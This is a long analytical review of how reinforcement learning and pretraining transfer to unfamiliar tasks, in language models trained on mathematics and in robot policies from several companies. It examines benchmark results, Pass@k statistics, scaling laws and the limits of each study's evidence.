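| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

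The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on 8 of the 14 outside benchmarks. Qwen improved on 8 and Gemma on only 4. Some of the changes are a point or less and may be noise, but Qwen's gain of almost 12 points in planning is substantial for a model trained only on mathematics.

The experiment doesn't show that the difference between Qwen and Gemma comes from the model family. The Qwen model came straight from pretraining, while Google had already trained the Gemma model to follow instructions. Qwen's rise from 11.8 to 53.6 percent on questions about a passage probably came more from learning to give a usable answer than from better reasoning. Gemma also learned much less mathematics from the same problems, so it had less to carry over to other tasks.

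The losses don't always mean that a model has lost a skill. One ToolUse prompt is a request for five facts about axolotls. Before training, Qwen made the single correct call to the tool. Afterwards, it still made that call but didn't stop there. It requested the tool's output, invented further steps and repeated the call, so the grader marked the response as wrong.

Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's mathematics training raised its CodeContests score to 30.2 percent and its planning score to 72.1. But tool use and instruction-following, which had already declined after training on mathematics alone, got slightly worse.

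Imitation improved Qwen's mathematics more than reinforcement learning did, but it also harmed its performance on other tasks more. After training on 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model, the model scored 63.0 percent on AIME 2024, but its scores fell on 10 of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. Gemma's scores fell on all 14. Both models scored zero on a science test, which suggests that they had stopped answering in the required format rather than forgotten all their science.

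### Why averages mislead

BoxNet is a puzzle about planning how to move boxes across a grid. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen's Pass@1 on BoxNet rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and its Pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent.

If the original model had a 3.8 percent chance of solving each problem, its Pass@1024 would have been 1 − 0.962^1024, or almost 100 percent. It was 34 percent, so the model solved about a third of the problems, succeeding in roughly 11 percent of its attempts at them, and never solved the rest. Pass@1, the average success rate, depends mostly on the problems the model solves fairly often, while Pass@1024 depends on those it almost never solves, so the two can move in opposite directions. For example, Gemma's Pass@1 on BoxNet fell from 9.1 to 7.3 percent while its Pass@1024 rose from 16 to 30 percent.

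Wider coverage isn't proof of new reasoning either. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, which gives it only about a 10 percent chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts. If training raises its success rate to one in 100, it will almost certainly solve the problem within that many. The model would seem to have gained a new ability, although it had only become more likely to do something it could already do.

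Small changes in coverage can also be noise. Qwen's coverage fell from 27 to 25 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and rose from 23 to 25 of the 30 in AIME 2025. For three of the four problems that changed, the difference was between one and three correct answers in 1,024 attempts. By Cheng and colleagues' test, chance would produce changes at least this large half the time.

The drops on some individual problems are far too large for that. One CodeContests problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The original Qwen model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the list first. After training on mathematics and coding, it failed all 1,024 attempts because every program was too slow. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the same training raised its number of successes from 0 to 74.

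### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues think reinforcement learning changes which strategies a model chooses. To examine this, they had Qwen answer 240 questions, 16 times each before training on mathematics and 16 times each after it, and had another language model label the strategies in the answers. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7 percent of the later answers used a strategy that was missing from the 16 earlier answers to the same question. These strategies may not have been new to the model, because a strategy it used in 5 percent of its answers would have a 44 percent chance of being missing from a set of 16.

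Their theory, as the last section described, separates choosing a strategy from carrying it out. The strategies come from a fixed list, and training makes those that work on the training problems more likely. How far this carries over to a new task depends on the overlap between the task and each training problem, meaning how similarly the model represents them. Let S be the strategies with the most support from training, weighted by overlap, and let M be the strategies that work on the new task. After long enough training, the model uses only the strategies in S, in the same proportions to one another as before. Its chance of picking one that works is:

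P(S and M) / P(S)

Both probabilities come from the original model on the new task. Suppose a puzzle can be solved only by working backwards, and the original model uses algebra 50 percent of the time, lists cases 30 percent and works backwards 20 percent. The chance of picking the right strategy doubles to 0.2/0.5, or 40 percent, if S contains listing cases and working backwards, but falls to zero if S contains algebra and listing cases. A task is forgotten in this sense when none of the strategies in S works on it.

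The same mechanism can widen coverage, by making a rare but useful strategy common enough to turn up within N attempts, or narrow it, by driving such a strategy out. According to the theory, imitation causes more forgetting because it supports only the strategies in the demonstrations, while reinforcement learning supports every strategy that leads to a right answer.

The proofs rest on several simplifying assumptions:

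- All tasks share one finite list of strategies, and training adds nothing to it.
- The model's representation of each problem stays fixed during training, and the training problems don't overlap with one another.
- Practice on the training problems doesn't change how well the model carries out a strategy on the new task.
- Training continues until the model settles, with only a vanishingly small penalty for moving away from the original model.

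For the result about coverage, they also assume that the model carries out every suitable strategy perfectly.

The fixed list of strategies matters most to the dispute because it rules out new strategies from the start. The theory therefore shows that a change in preferences could produce both the gains and the losses, but not that reinforcement learning never teaches anything new. Cheng and colleagues also use the theory to interpret results they already had. To predict which tasks a model will forget, they would need to measure its strategies and overlaps before training.

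### Sutskever's comparison with people

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the weakness is more fundamental. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who does well after 100. He argued that the second will probably have the better career and that today's models are like the first. He also suspects that companies design reinforcement learning tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would help explain why models score well on tests but make basic mistakes in practical use.

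Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so easily. But mathematics and coding are too recent for evolution to explain people's ability to learn them, so he infers that people have a better way of learning. He supports this with examples rather than measurements, and he combines the claim that people need less practice with the claim that what they learn carries over further.

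Cheng and colleagues' results fit the second claim. It would be odd for a person to get worse at following instructions after practising competition mathematics. But the models they tested had only 12 and 14 billion parameters and were trained on a narrow set of problems, so the losses might be smaller in a larger model with more varied training.

There is also evidence of transfer from artificial problems. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on logic puzzles with made-up words. Average scores on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks rose by up to 10.66 percentage points. Transfer depended on the content of the training as well as the amount. Training on puzzles with only "if-then" rules soon stopped helping, but scores kept rising when the puzzles also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all".

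This is good evidence that models can generalise, but neither study compared them with people. A student might gain much more than 10 points from the same practice. To test Sutskever's claim, researchers would have to give people and models the same practice problems and then the same unfamiliar tasks.

### Forecasting gains on other tasks

Cheng and colleagues come closest to a law for transfer, with the coding and planning curves described in the last section. But they fitted a separate curve for each benchmark and each set of training problems, and only after observing the first part of each run. A developer therefore can't use the curves to predict, before training starts, whether mathematics will help with planning.

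Their fitted ceilings are also unreliable outside mathematics. For Qwen trained on mathematics and coding, the ceiling on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench was 48.5 percent when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0 percent when they measured it in training steps. The model had already reached 36.7 percent, so the remaining gain would be about 12 points by the first estimate and little more than one by the second. For the version trained only on mathematics, the fitted ceiling was 100 percent, with half the gain still to come after a million GPU-hours.

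Other laws predict different things. The *IsoCompute Playbook* deliberately used test problems similar to the training problems for its main results, and checked separately whether generating more answers per problem also helped on other tasks. Wang and colleagues found that the number of training steps needed to reach 90 percent accuracy on their puzzles grows as D^γ, where D is the depth of the proof and γ is between 1.05 and 2.60. Doubling the depth therefore takes about two to six times as many steps, but the law doesn't predict how much the training helps on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues forecast scores after post-training, but they base the forecast on the compute used for pretraining.

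A developer who wants to know whether ten times as much reinforcement learning on mathematics will improve a model's planning has to run the training and measure planning along the way. The developer should also test skills such as tool use and instruction-following, because these can get worse while the mathematics score rises.

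## Robots given tasks they were not trained on

In 2025 and 2026, several companies reported robots doing tasks that nobody had deliberately included in their training data, often with success rates of around 60 to 80 percent. Training on more varied tasks seems to help. But the most detailed scaling curve for unfamiliar tasks comes from one company's own tests, and it measures training data in hours rather than number of tasks.

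### New rooms, new objects and new tasks

A robot in a new room does a familiar task in a different place, and a robot given a new object has to adapt its grip to a different shape. A new task changes the goal, so the robot needs different movements, or familiar ones in a different order. Lin and colleagues tested new rooms and objects one task at a time. Xiaomi tested four tasks, all of which were in its post-training data.

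A policy learns to handle a kind of variation only if its training data contains it. If every recording shows someone pouring water, but in many different kitchens, the policy may learn to pour in any kitchen, but it doesn't need the instruction to choose what to do. Adding more kitchens won't teach it to put a mug in the sink. If the data covers several tasks but each is recorded in its own room, the policy can still infer the task from the camera image without using the instruction. To prepare a policy for new tasks, developers therefore need to train it on more tasks and more varied ones, ideally with different tasks recorded in the same surroundings.

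Tasks are harder to count than rooms because opening a jar and opening a bottle, for example, could be one task or two. The exponent of a fitted scaling law would depend on that choice. Researchers can at least count tasks exactly in a simulator that generates them with a program.

### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train an agent in XLand, a simulated 3D world with more than 10^40 possible tasks. Each task has its own goal, layout and rules. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, a rule might replace them with a purple cube. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment.

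The agent gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The world resets between trials, but the agent keeps its memory. Its network weights stay fixed during testing, so any improvement comes from what it remembers.

The DeepMind team tested the agent on 1,000 generated tasks held out of training and on 30 hand-designed single-player tasks. With more trials, the agent improved on over 80 percent of the generated tasks. On the hand-designed tasks, its scores rose about as quickly as those of human players, although the players reported lag.

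The team then varied three things:

- the size of the agent's main network, from 6 million to 265 million parameters
- the length of its memory, from 600 to 4,200 time steps
- the pool of training tasks, from 200 million to 25 billion

For network size and memory, the results were roughly consistent with a power law:

1 − y = k × x^(−a)

Here x is the size of the network or the length of the memory, y is the agent's score relative to a version fine-tuned on the test tasks, and k and a are constants. Lin and colleagues used the same form for robots. For Bauer and colleagues' agent, the lines were steeper when it had more trials, so a larger network helped more with learning during the test than with the first attempt. Bauer and colleagues describe the range of network sizes as three orders of magnitude, but the largest network, with 265 million parameters, is only 44 times the size of the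 smallest, with 6 million. They also note that the largest network isn't always the best choice when its extra compute is counted.

Training on the larger task pool gave better scores on held-out tasks, especially for the larger of the two networks. This supports using more training tasks, but two pool sizes are too few to show how scores change as the number of tasks grows.

All of the generated test tasks also came from the same program as the training tasks. The agent couldn't do one hand-made task that human players could, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such tool use is extremely rare in XLand. Even billions of generated tasks may leave out a skill if the program rarely produces tasks that require it.

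### From new homes to new tasks

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has tested real robots first in new homes and then on new tasks. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) studied mostly familiar chores, such as putting dishes in a sink, and found that a robot trained in 104 locations nearly matched one trained in the test homes.

The model had also been pretrained on recordings from other robots. Only 2.4 percent of the examples in the first stage of training showed mobile robots doing household tasks. Without the wider training mixture, the model did much worse, even when it had data from the test homes. The full model also did worse when laboratory recordings of many other tasks were left out, which suggests that varied training data helps even with familiar chores.

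With more locations, the robot also became better at picking up objects that people named, but improved more slowly on categories of object missing from its robot data. Training on images and text from the web especially helped with those categories. Black and colleagues tested only six different numbers of locations and didn't fit a scaling law to the results.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) moved on to new tasks. During training, its 5-billion-parameter model received a command and could also receive the next step in words, a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards, and labels for the speed and quality of the recording. These labels let the model learn from clumsy attempts without copying them when asked for good work. In a laundry-folding test, adding lower-quality recordings kept improving the model trained with labels but could make the version trained without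 labels worse.

The robot could scoop rice into a cooker, press the plunger of a French press and wipe a pair of headphones without any robot recordings made for these tasks. It could also move food from a microwave to a fridge when another model generated pictures of the intermediate goals, although the training data showed robots moving food only in the other direction.

Cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer was too complex for a single command, so a person had to give the robot instructions one step at a time, such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then trained a model on such instructions, and it guided the robot about as well as the person had. They didn't have to record new movements, but a person still had to supply the plan.

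They also tested whether the model could do a task it had learned on a different robot. It had learned to fold shirts with small arms, and it succeeded in 80 percent of attempts with a larger, heavier pair for which there were no laundry recordings. Ten experienced operators, also folding shirts with those arms for the first time, succeeded in 80.6 percent.

Robots succeeded 60 to 80 percent of the time on unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot, and often over 90 percent of the time on familiar tasks. A robot that fails at 20 to 40 percent of new tasks would still need supervision in most kitchens.

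Ai and colleagues tested whether variety helps by training two models on equal amounts of data, one without the fifth that had the most varied tasks and the other without a random fifth. The first did much worse on unseen short tasks. This is the most direct evidence here that the variety of training tasks affects performance on new ones. But the most varied fifth may also have contained the recordings most similar to the test tasks, so variety may not explain the whole difference. Like the comparison of two task pools in XLand, this one doesn't give a curve of performance against variety.

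Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure which tasks are truly unseen, since a similar movement may appear elsewhere in their data under another name or as part of another task. They argue that this makes little practical difference, because a robot that recombines old skills saves its owner from collecting new data. It matters much more for a scaling law, since performance on unseen tasks could improve with dataset size simply because a larger dataset is more likely to contain something close to the test.

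### One demonstration as a prompt

In-context learning means doing a new task from an example in the model's input, without any change to its weights. DeepMind's agent learned this way from its own attempts. In 2026, robotics companies reported models that do so from a single demonstration.

Paxton (2026) argues in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* that language is too vague for many tasks. The instruction "put away the groceries" leaves out where the milk goes and which way the labels should face, but a video shows both. Earlier systems followed videos for a limited range of tasks, such as picking up and placing objects. Paxton thinks recent results from four companies show conclusively that the method scales.

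The most detailed evidence is in Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, a blog post from August 2026. In pretraining, the S1 model learned every task from a demonstration, which could show a different scene or body. After watching one video, S1 potted a plant, cooked a pancake, made pour-over coffee and assembled a kit. These tasks took up to ten minutes, and the company says none of them was in the training data.

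Skild used the same data and compute to train two kinds of policy, one that took its instructions from a video and one that took them from language. The amount of training data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 hours. On familiar tasks, the language version did better with 1,000 hours (53 percent against 43), but the video version overtook it as the data grew. On unseen tasks with 100,000 hours, the video version scored 66 percent and the language version 9 percent.

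These percentages are success rates for single steps, not for whole tasks completed without help. When the robot failed a step, a person corrected the problem so that the next step could be tested. With an independent 66 percent chance of success at each step, a robot would complete a ten-step task without a failure less than 2 percent of the time. S1 can sometimes recover from its mistakes, so its actual completion rate may be higher.

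The policy shown a video also gets much more information than the one given language, because a video shows how to flip a pancake. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from better instructions. Physical Intelligence's model did far better than 9 percent with language on its own unseen tasks, so that figure is not a general limit for language, though those tasks may have been easier.

Skild AI calls its scaling laws "predictable", but the post doesn't give a formula or compare a forecast with the result of a larger run. Skild AI also measured the data only in hours. A larger dataset usually contains more tasks as well as more recordings of each, so the curve can't show which of the two helped.

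Generalist AI's GEN-1.5, also released in August, needs a demonstration of only 3 to 12 seconds. *Il robot impara gesti osservando per pochi secondi* (Bai, 2026) reports an average success rate of 59 percent on ten manipulation tasks. The tasks were short and simple, such as opening a jar or pulling down a zip, according to Xataka's *Hasta ahora había que entrenar a un robot para cada tarea nueva*. The company confirmed to Wired that skills learned this way were less reliable than trained ones.

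Generalist says it didn't train GEN-1.5 for in-context learning and can't fully explain why the ability emerged. Paxton writes that robot models often need specific training for in-context learning, as S1 had, so GEN-1.5 may be an exception. Generalist pretrained it on over half a million hours of data, but one model's success rate doesn't show how the ability grows with data.

Some researchers use a general language model instead of a specialised robot model. RoboICL, a method from Samsung and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a few demonstrations without changing its weights, according to 机器之心's *看一遍就会，三星&上交提出RoboICL新方法，GPT-6 Astra多项机器人操控评测全面领先* (2026).

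### Language models at the top of a robot ranking

By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and second in the Robot Intelligence Index, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Both are general language models that control robots by writing code, and they ranked ahead of every model built specifically for robots. Playground, which produces the index, sells evaluations of robot models and so benefits from interest in its rankings.

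The index combines results from several benchmarks into a rating on the same scale as Elo. The odds are about 100 to 1 in favour of GPT-6.2 Astra outscoring π0, Physical Intelligence's 2024 model, on the same benchmark. However, π0 is a weak baseline. It ranks 20th of 21 policies on the leaderboard for RoboLab, a benchmark run by NVIDIA, with 27 successes in 420 attempts on one set of tests.

Playground also gives a figure that doesn't depend on π0. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months, after rising from 17 to 25 percent over the previous year. This is good evidence of rapid progress, though the 80 percent threshold can exaggerate it. If a policy's success rate on a group of similar tasks improves from 75 to 85 percent, the whole group is added to the share at once.

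Results on the hardest tasks are much weaker. The top language model fully completes one in ten of them on the real robots of the RoboDojo-RC benchmark. Counting failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model use, which works out to about 3 minutes and nearly $12 per attempt.

RoboDojo-RC is probably a version of *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark that includes eight tasks with unfamiliar instructions. The skills those tasks require appear in the training data in other contexts. *RoboDojo* has 42 simulated and 18 real tasks, and the simulated ones also test memory, precision and long sequences of actions. A robot can therefore score highly by doing familiar things more accurately, so the index doesn't directly measure how well robots handle new tasks.

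Robot policies are hard to compare in general. In *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, Paxton points out that robotics has many benchmarks but few up-to-date leaderboards.

### Progress over time and the source of the skill

Playground reports that the leading policy's odds against π0 doubled about every five months for two years and have doubled about every five weeks since September. This trend isn't a scaling law, because it relates performance to time rather than to an input such as data or compute. OpenAI could have changed the data, the compute, the training method or all three between models, so a robotics company can't use the trend to predict what ten times as much data would achieve.

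The recent trend also depends heavily on two releases. Through most of the autumn, the leader's odds stayed near 20 to 1. Then, within eight days, Claude Fable 5.2 raised them to 50 to 1 and GPT-6.2 Astra raised them to 104 to 1. If both companies had released their models a month later, the same calculation in November would have shown much slower growth. Playground projects that in a year the top system would complete about nine in ten of the hardest tasks at the recent pace, but only about a quarter at the two-year pace.

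The ranking is more useful as evidence of where robot skill comes from. Across 21 language models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding ability and robot ratings. The abilities a model uses in coding also help it break a robot task into steps, calculate positions and correct a plan that fails, though coding doesn't teach it physical facts such as the weight of a cup. Epoch AI had expected language models to increasingly help with understanding tasks and tracking progress through them. Playground's results suggest that these abilities also help a lot when the model itself controls the robot.

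Language models handle more of a robot's control in some setups than in others. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models several ways to operate robots, from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. If other software plans the arm's path, for example, the language model only has to choose where the arm should go, and its success depends partly on that software.

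However, coding ability doesn't explain the newest results. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than expected from its coding score, and Claude Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher. Accounting for general intelligence scores as well hardly changes these gaps. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, by contrast, stays close to the trend.

Playground believes that laboratories are now fine-tuning language models specifically for robots, but accepts that it can't identify the cause of the latest gains from its public results. If it is right, the gains may come partly from practice on tasks like those in the benchmarks, and are weaker evidence of how well the models handle unfamiliar ones. Evaluators could check by testing the models on tasks invented after the models were released, and developers could disclose how much robot data they used.

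## Specialising: how much task data general pretraining saves

The owner of a packing line wants a robot that does one job and almost never fails. A model pretrained on many tasks still has to learn that job, but it may need far fewer examples than a model trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues found in 2021 that this saving follows a power law for language models. Robotics companies now report success rates of about 99 percent on some tasks after roughly an hour of task data, but their reports don't include a comparable law. Getting from 99 to 99.9 percent will probably take practice on the task itself.

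### The data that pretraining replaces

For *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, the study that compared models pretrained on English with models trained only on Python, Hernandez and colleagues also pretrained some models on an equal mix of text and other programming languages. They fine-tuned every pretrained model on Python and worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They call this amount the effective data transferred, D_T:

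D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, N is the number of parameters, and k, α and β are fitted constants. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python.

| Pretraining data | k | α | β | D_T as a multiple of D_F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 475 |
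| Half text, half other code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 | 1,800 |

For the model pretrained on text, the calculation is:

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 142 million characters

Pretraining therefore replaces about 475 times as much Python as the model received. Hernandez and colleagues' chart of their measurements puts the figure for the same example at about 1,000, so the formula can be off by a factor of two for a single model.

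The saving is greatest when task data is scarce. With ten times as much Python, D_T grows by a factor of only 1.5, so the multiple drops from 475 to about 72. Larger models benefit more from pretraining. A model ten times larger raises D_T by a factor of 2.4, about the same as using a hundred times as much fine-tuning data.

The law holds only while Python is scarce. Hernandez and colleagues estimated how much Python a model of each size needs to come within 1 percent of the loss it would reach with unlimited data, and the law fits well up to about a tenth of that amount. Near the full amount, small models ossified, meaning that pretraining kept them from adapting fully to Python. Pretrained models with 1 million parameters did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch once both had more than about 100 million characters of Python.

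This law has no term for the amount of pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds one, using a language model with 2.8 billion parameters:

L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

L is the loss on the new data, p is the number of pretraining tokens, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is the irreducible loss. G is the "transfer gap", the part of the bracket that pretraining cannot remove. The exponents are constants unrelated to those in the 2021 law.

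Solving for f gives the task data needed to reach a chosen loss:

f = ((A × p^−α + G) / (L − E))^(1/β)

If β is 0.2 and more pretraining halves the bracket, the model needs 32 (2^5) times less task data. But once the pretraining term is much smaller than G, further pretraining saves almost no task data. According to the study itself, a different formula might predict the data better. Tan and colleagues' 2025 law for reinforcement learning can't predict how much task data pretraining saves, because it has no term for pretraining either.

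Hernandez and colleagues suggest a cheap test for anyone deciding whether to buy more task data: fine-tuning on 1 percent and 10 percent of the existing data to see how much the rest helps. A robotics company could do the same, but it would have to fit its own constants because the 2021 law covers only predicting Python code.

### GEN-1 and an hour of robot data

In April 2026, Generalist AI announced that GEN-1 had reached "mastery of simple physical tasks". The company uses "mastery" to mean a combination of reliability, speed and the ability to improvise when something goes wrong. GEN-1 used about one hour of robot data for each task. Its pretraining included no robot data, so it had to learn both the task and how to control the robot from that hour.

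GEN-1 succeeded in 99 percent of attempts at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones, compared with an average of 64 percent for GEN-0. In some tests, GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data.

GEN-1 was also faster, folding a box in 12.1 seconds, while GEN-0 and Physical Intelligence's π0 took about 34 seconds with identical boxes. It packed a phone in 15.5 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0. Generalist says the model can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task.

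The company also showed long runs without human intervention. If every attempt in a run succeeded, the number of attempts limits how high the true failure rate is likely to be. The last column gives that limit at 95 percent confidence.

| Task | Attempts in a row | Highest likely failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.4% |
| Packing phones | 100 | 3.0% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 1.5% |
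| Servicing robot vacuums | 200 | 1.5% |
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 0.17% |

Only the block-packing run is long enough to suggest a success rate above 99.8 percent. Even this estimate is uncertain, because Generalist chose which runs to show, and a run without intervention could still include a badly packed block.

Generalist describes mastery as a threshold but gives no minimum score and no measure of improvisation. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from pretraining. GEN-1 had about 1.9 times as much pretraining data as GEN-0. On the curve that fits Xiaomi's results, that much extra data would lower the average failure rate from 36 to about 30 percent, but GEN-1 lowered it to about 1 percent. Generalist's robots may follow a steeper curve, but most of the gain probably came from the other changes, including more compute, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new ways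 of running the model. Generalist also says some tasks it tried did not reach a 99 percent success rate.

### Xiaomi's four new tasks

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes fine-tuning in more detail and reports lower success rates. Xiaomi chose four tasks absent from its own robot data: packing a phone, loading a washing machine, refilling a printer with paper and packing a box. It fine-tuned its model once on 144 hours of data for all four tasks together, and once on a quarter of that data, 36 hours.

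With 36 hours, the model succeeded in 75 percent of attempts, compared with 40 percent for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. The gap was widest in refilling the printer, where Xiaomi's model succeeded 70 percent of the time and the better of two older models succeeded 20 percent of the time. All the models improved with more task data, and all reached 100 percent at packing the box.

Each model had only ten attempts per task, so a difference on one task could be partly luck, but luck is unlikely to explain the overall difference of 35 points. However, Xiaomi's post-training had already included data from its own robots, which may have made the model easier to adapt to the robots in the test. The comparison therefore shows that the whole system learns new tasks from less data, but not how much of the saving comes from the 100,000 hours of pretraining. To calculate a D_T for robots, Xiaomi would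 have to train the same model from scratch on increasing amounts of task data until it performed as well as the pretrained one.

### Why the last few percent matter

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the robot can't recover from a mistake. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, the robot completes the task 82 percent of the time (0.99^20). At 99.9 percent per step, it completes the task 98 percent of the time. For a robot that attempts the task 1,000 times a day, that improvement would reduce failures from about 180 a day to 20.

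Longer tasks are also harder in practice. On the simulated benchmark RoboCasa365, Xiaomi's model completed 80 percent of tasks that need a single skill but only 57 percent of tasks that combine several, even though it had trained on both kinds.

Recovering from mistakes helps as much as avoiding them. If a robot gets a step right 99 percent of the time and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, it completes the step 99.9 percent of the time. This is a good reason for Generalist to include improvisation in its definition of mastery, although some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be fixed.

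More pretraining alone looks like an impractical way to remove the last failures. In Xiaomi's tests in new rooms, the failure rate was 25 percent after 20,000 hours of pretraining. If the trend in those results continued, lowering it to 1 percent would take about 46,000 times as much data, or some 900 million hours. Three data points can't support a forecast that far out, but the estimate helps explain why companies have robots practise the job itself.

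### Practice on a single task

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence uses reinforcement learning to do this. Their method, Recap, starts from a pretrained model that has already learned the task from demonstrations. It then repeats three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take control to correct a mistake.
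2. A second network learns to estimate how far the robot is from completing the task at any moment. This shows which actions helped and which ones set the robot back.
3. The robot model trains on all the actions, each with a label for whether it was better than expected. When the robot works, the developers ask the model for the better kind.

The robot therefore learns from its failures as well as its successes. Compared with a model fine-tuned only on demonstrations, Recap more than doubled successes per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90 percent on every main task except varied laundry.

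The highest figure, 97 percent, comes from a much narrower test. The robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a flat position in which the earlier model often made mistakes. It reached that figure after two rounds of practice with 600 attempts each.

Assembling boxes took more practice. The robot did two rounds of 960 attempts each, and people could step in during 360 of the attempts in each round. If every attempt lasted the full ten minutes allowed, that would be 320 hours of robot time. Successes per hour fell after the first round, then rose to double the starting level after the second. A company that stopped after the first round would have concluded that practice made the robot slower. Three measurements, one before practice and one after each round, are too few to establish a curve.

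A robot can also practise only the most difficult part of a task. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a small network learns to adjust the large model's proposed movements, while the large model stays fixed. The company applied this to driving a tiny screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a power cord. The robot learned to do the most precise part of these tasks up to three times faster.

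Learning to plug in the Ethernet cable took only 15 minutes of robot data, or two hours including time spent resetting the equipment. Half of the trained robot's attempts were faster than any of the human demonstrations. But the company reports successes per ten minutes, which combines speed with reliability. A robot that works twice as fast but fails on the same share of attempts would score twice as high, so a factory can't use this measure to tell how often someone would have to step in.

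### A curve that might reach 99.9 percent

The robot curves in earlier sections mostly stop at success rates of around 90 percent or lower. *KinetIQ Ascend* reports higher rates. It comes from Humanoid, which builds robots for factories and warehouses and is aiming for 99.9 percent success. After days of reinforcement learning on real robots, success at handing over items from a cluttered container rose from 80 to 98 percent, and success at lifting a container with two arms rose from 78 to 99 percent.

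Humanoid also plotted success against training time for one task, both in simulation and on a real robot. The two curves matched over the range the real robot had covered, and the simulated curve continued to 100 percent success. The company concludes that more robot time alone will close the remaining gap.

That is too confident, because two curves can match at lower success rates and separate later, especially if the last failures come from things the simulator leaves out, such as a worn gripper or an unusual item. Humanoid also doesn't give a formula for the curve, so there is no numerical forecast to test.

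Humanoid's results also show how easily a company can mistake a change in conditions for learning. In one run, the reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75. But Humanoid had kept using the untrained policy in about a tenth of the attempts, and the reward for those attempts rose just as much, so training had achieved nothing. Humanoid says it makes the same comparison for every gain it reports, which makes those gains more credible.

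Testing whether a robot meets the target also takes a long time. To be 95 percent confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a company needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At three minutes per attempt, one point on the curve takes 150 hours of testing.

### General models and specialists

Some developers expect a single general model to replace specialists. The best evidence for this comes from Ai and colleagues, whose model π0.7 performed about as well as the separate Recap models at making espresso, assembling boxes and folding laundry, without fine-tuning for any one task. It achieved more successes per hour than they did with boxes and varied laundry. Physical Intelligence also quotes a partner that packs online orders as saying that reliability has improved with each new general model, but praise from a business partner is weak evidence.

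However, π0.7 had trained on recordings of earlier models at work, including some that had practised with reinforcement learning. When Ai and colleagues left out all the recordings of robots working on their own during evaluations, the model did significantly worse on every one of the Recap tasks. Some of those recordings were of ordinary models, so the test doesn't show how much π0.7 learned from specialists, but it does show that robots' own attempts were important to the general model's success. The company needs only one model at the end, but robots still had to practise before it was trained.

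Others argue that reliable work will always need such practice. Humanoid says a robot that only imitates people can't exceed their speed or quality and never learns the consequences of failure. Physical Intelligence made a similar argument in 2025, comparing a robot to an athlete who has to train. A model can do better than the average demonstrator, as π0.7 does, if labels mark which recordings to copy, but a person or robot has to produce the good recordings first.

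Humanoid's results also offer some support for general models. A robot that practised picking up one object got better at picking up others, and practising only the hardest part of a task improved the whole task. These results are more encouraging than those from the language models that lost some skills after reinforcement learning on mathematics. If they hold for many tasks, practising a few could make a general model more reliable at the rest.

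In the 2024 formula for language models, this disagreement is about the size of the transfer gap. If the gap is close to zero, enough pretraining makes task data almost unnecessary, but if it is large, every demanding job will need its own data. The companies discussed here haven't reported measuring the gap for robots.

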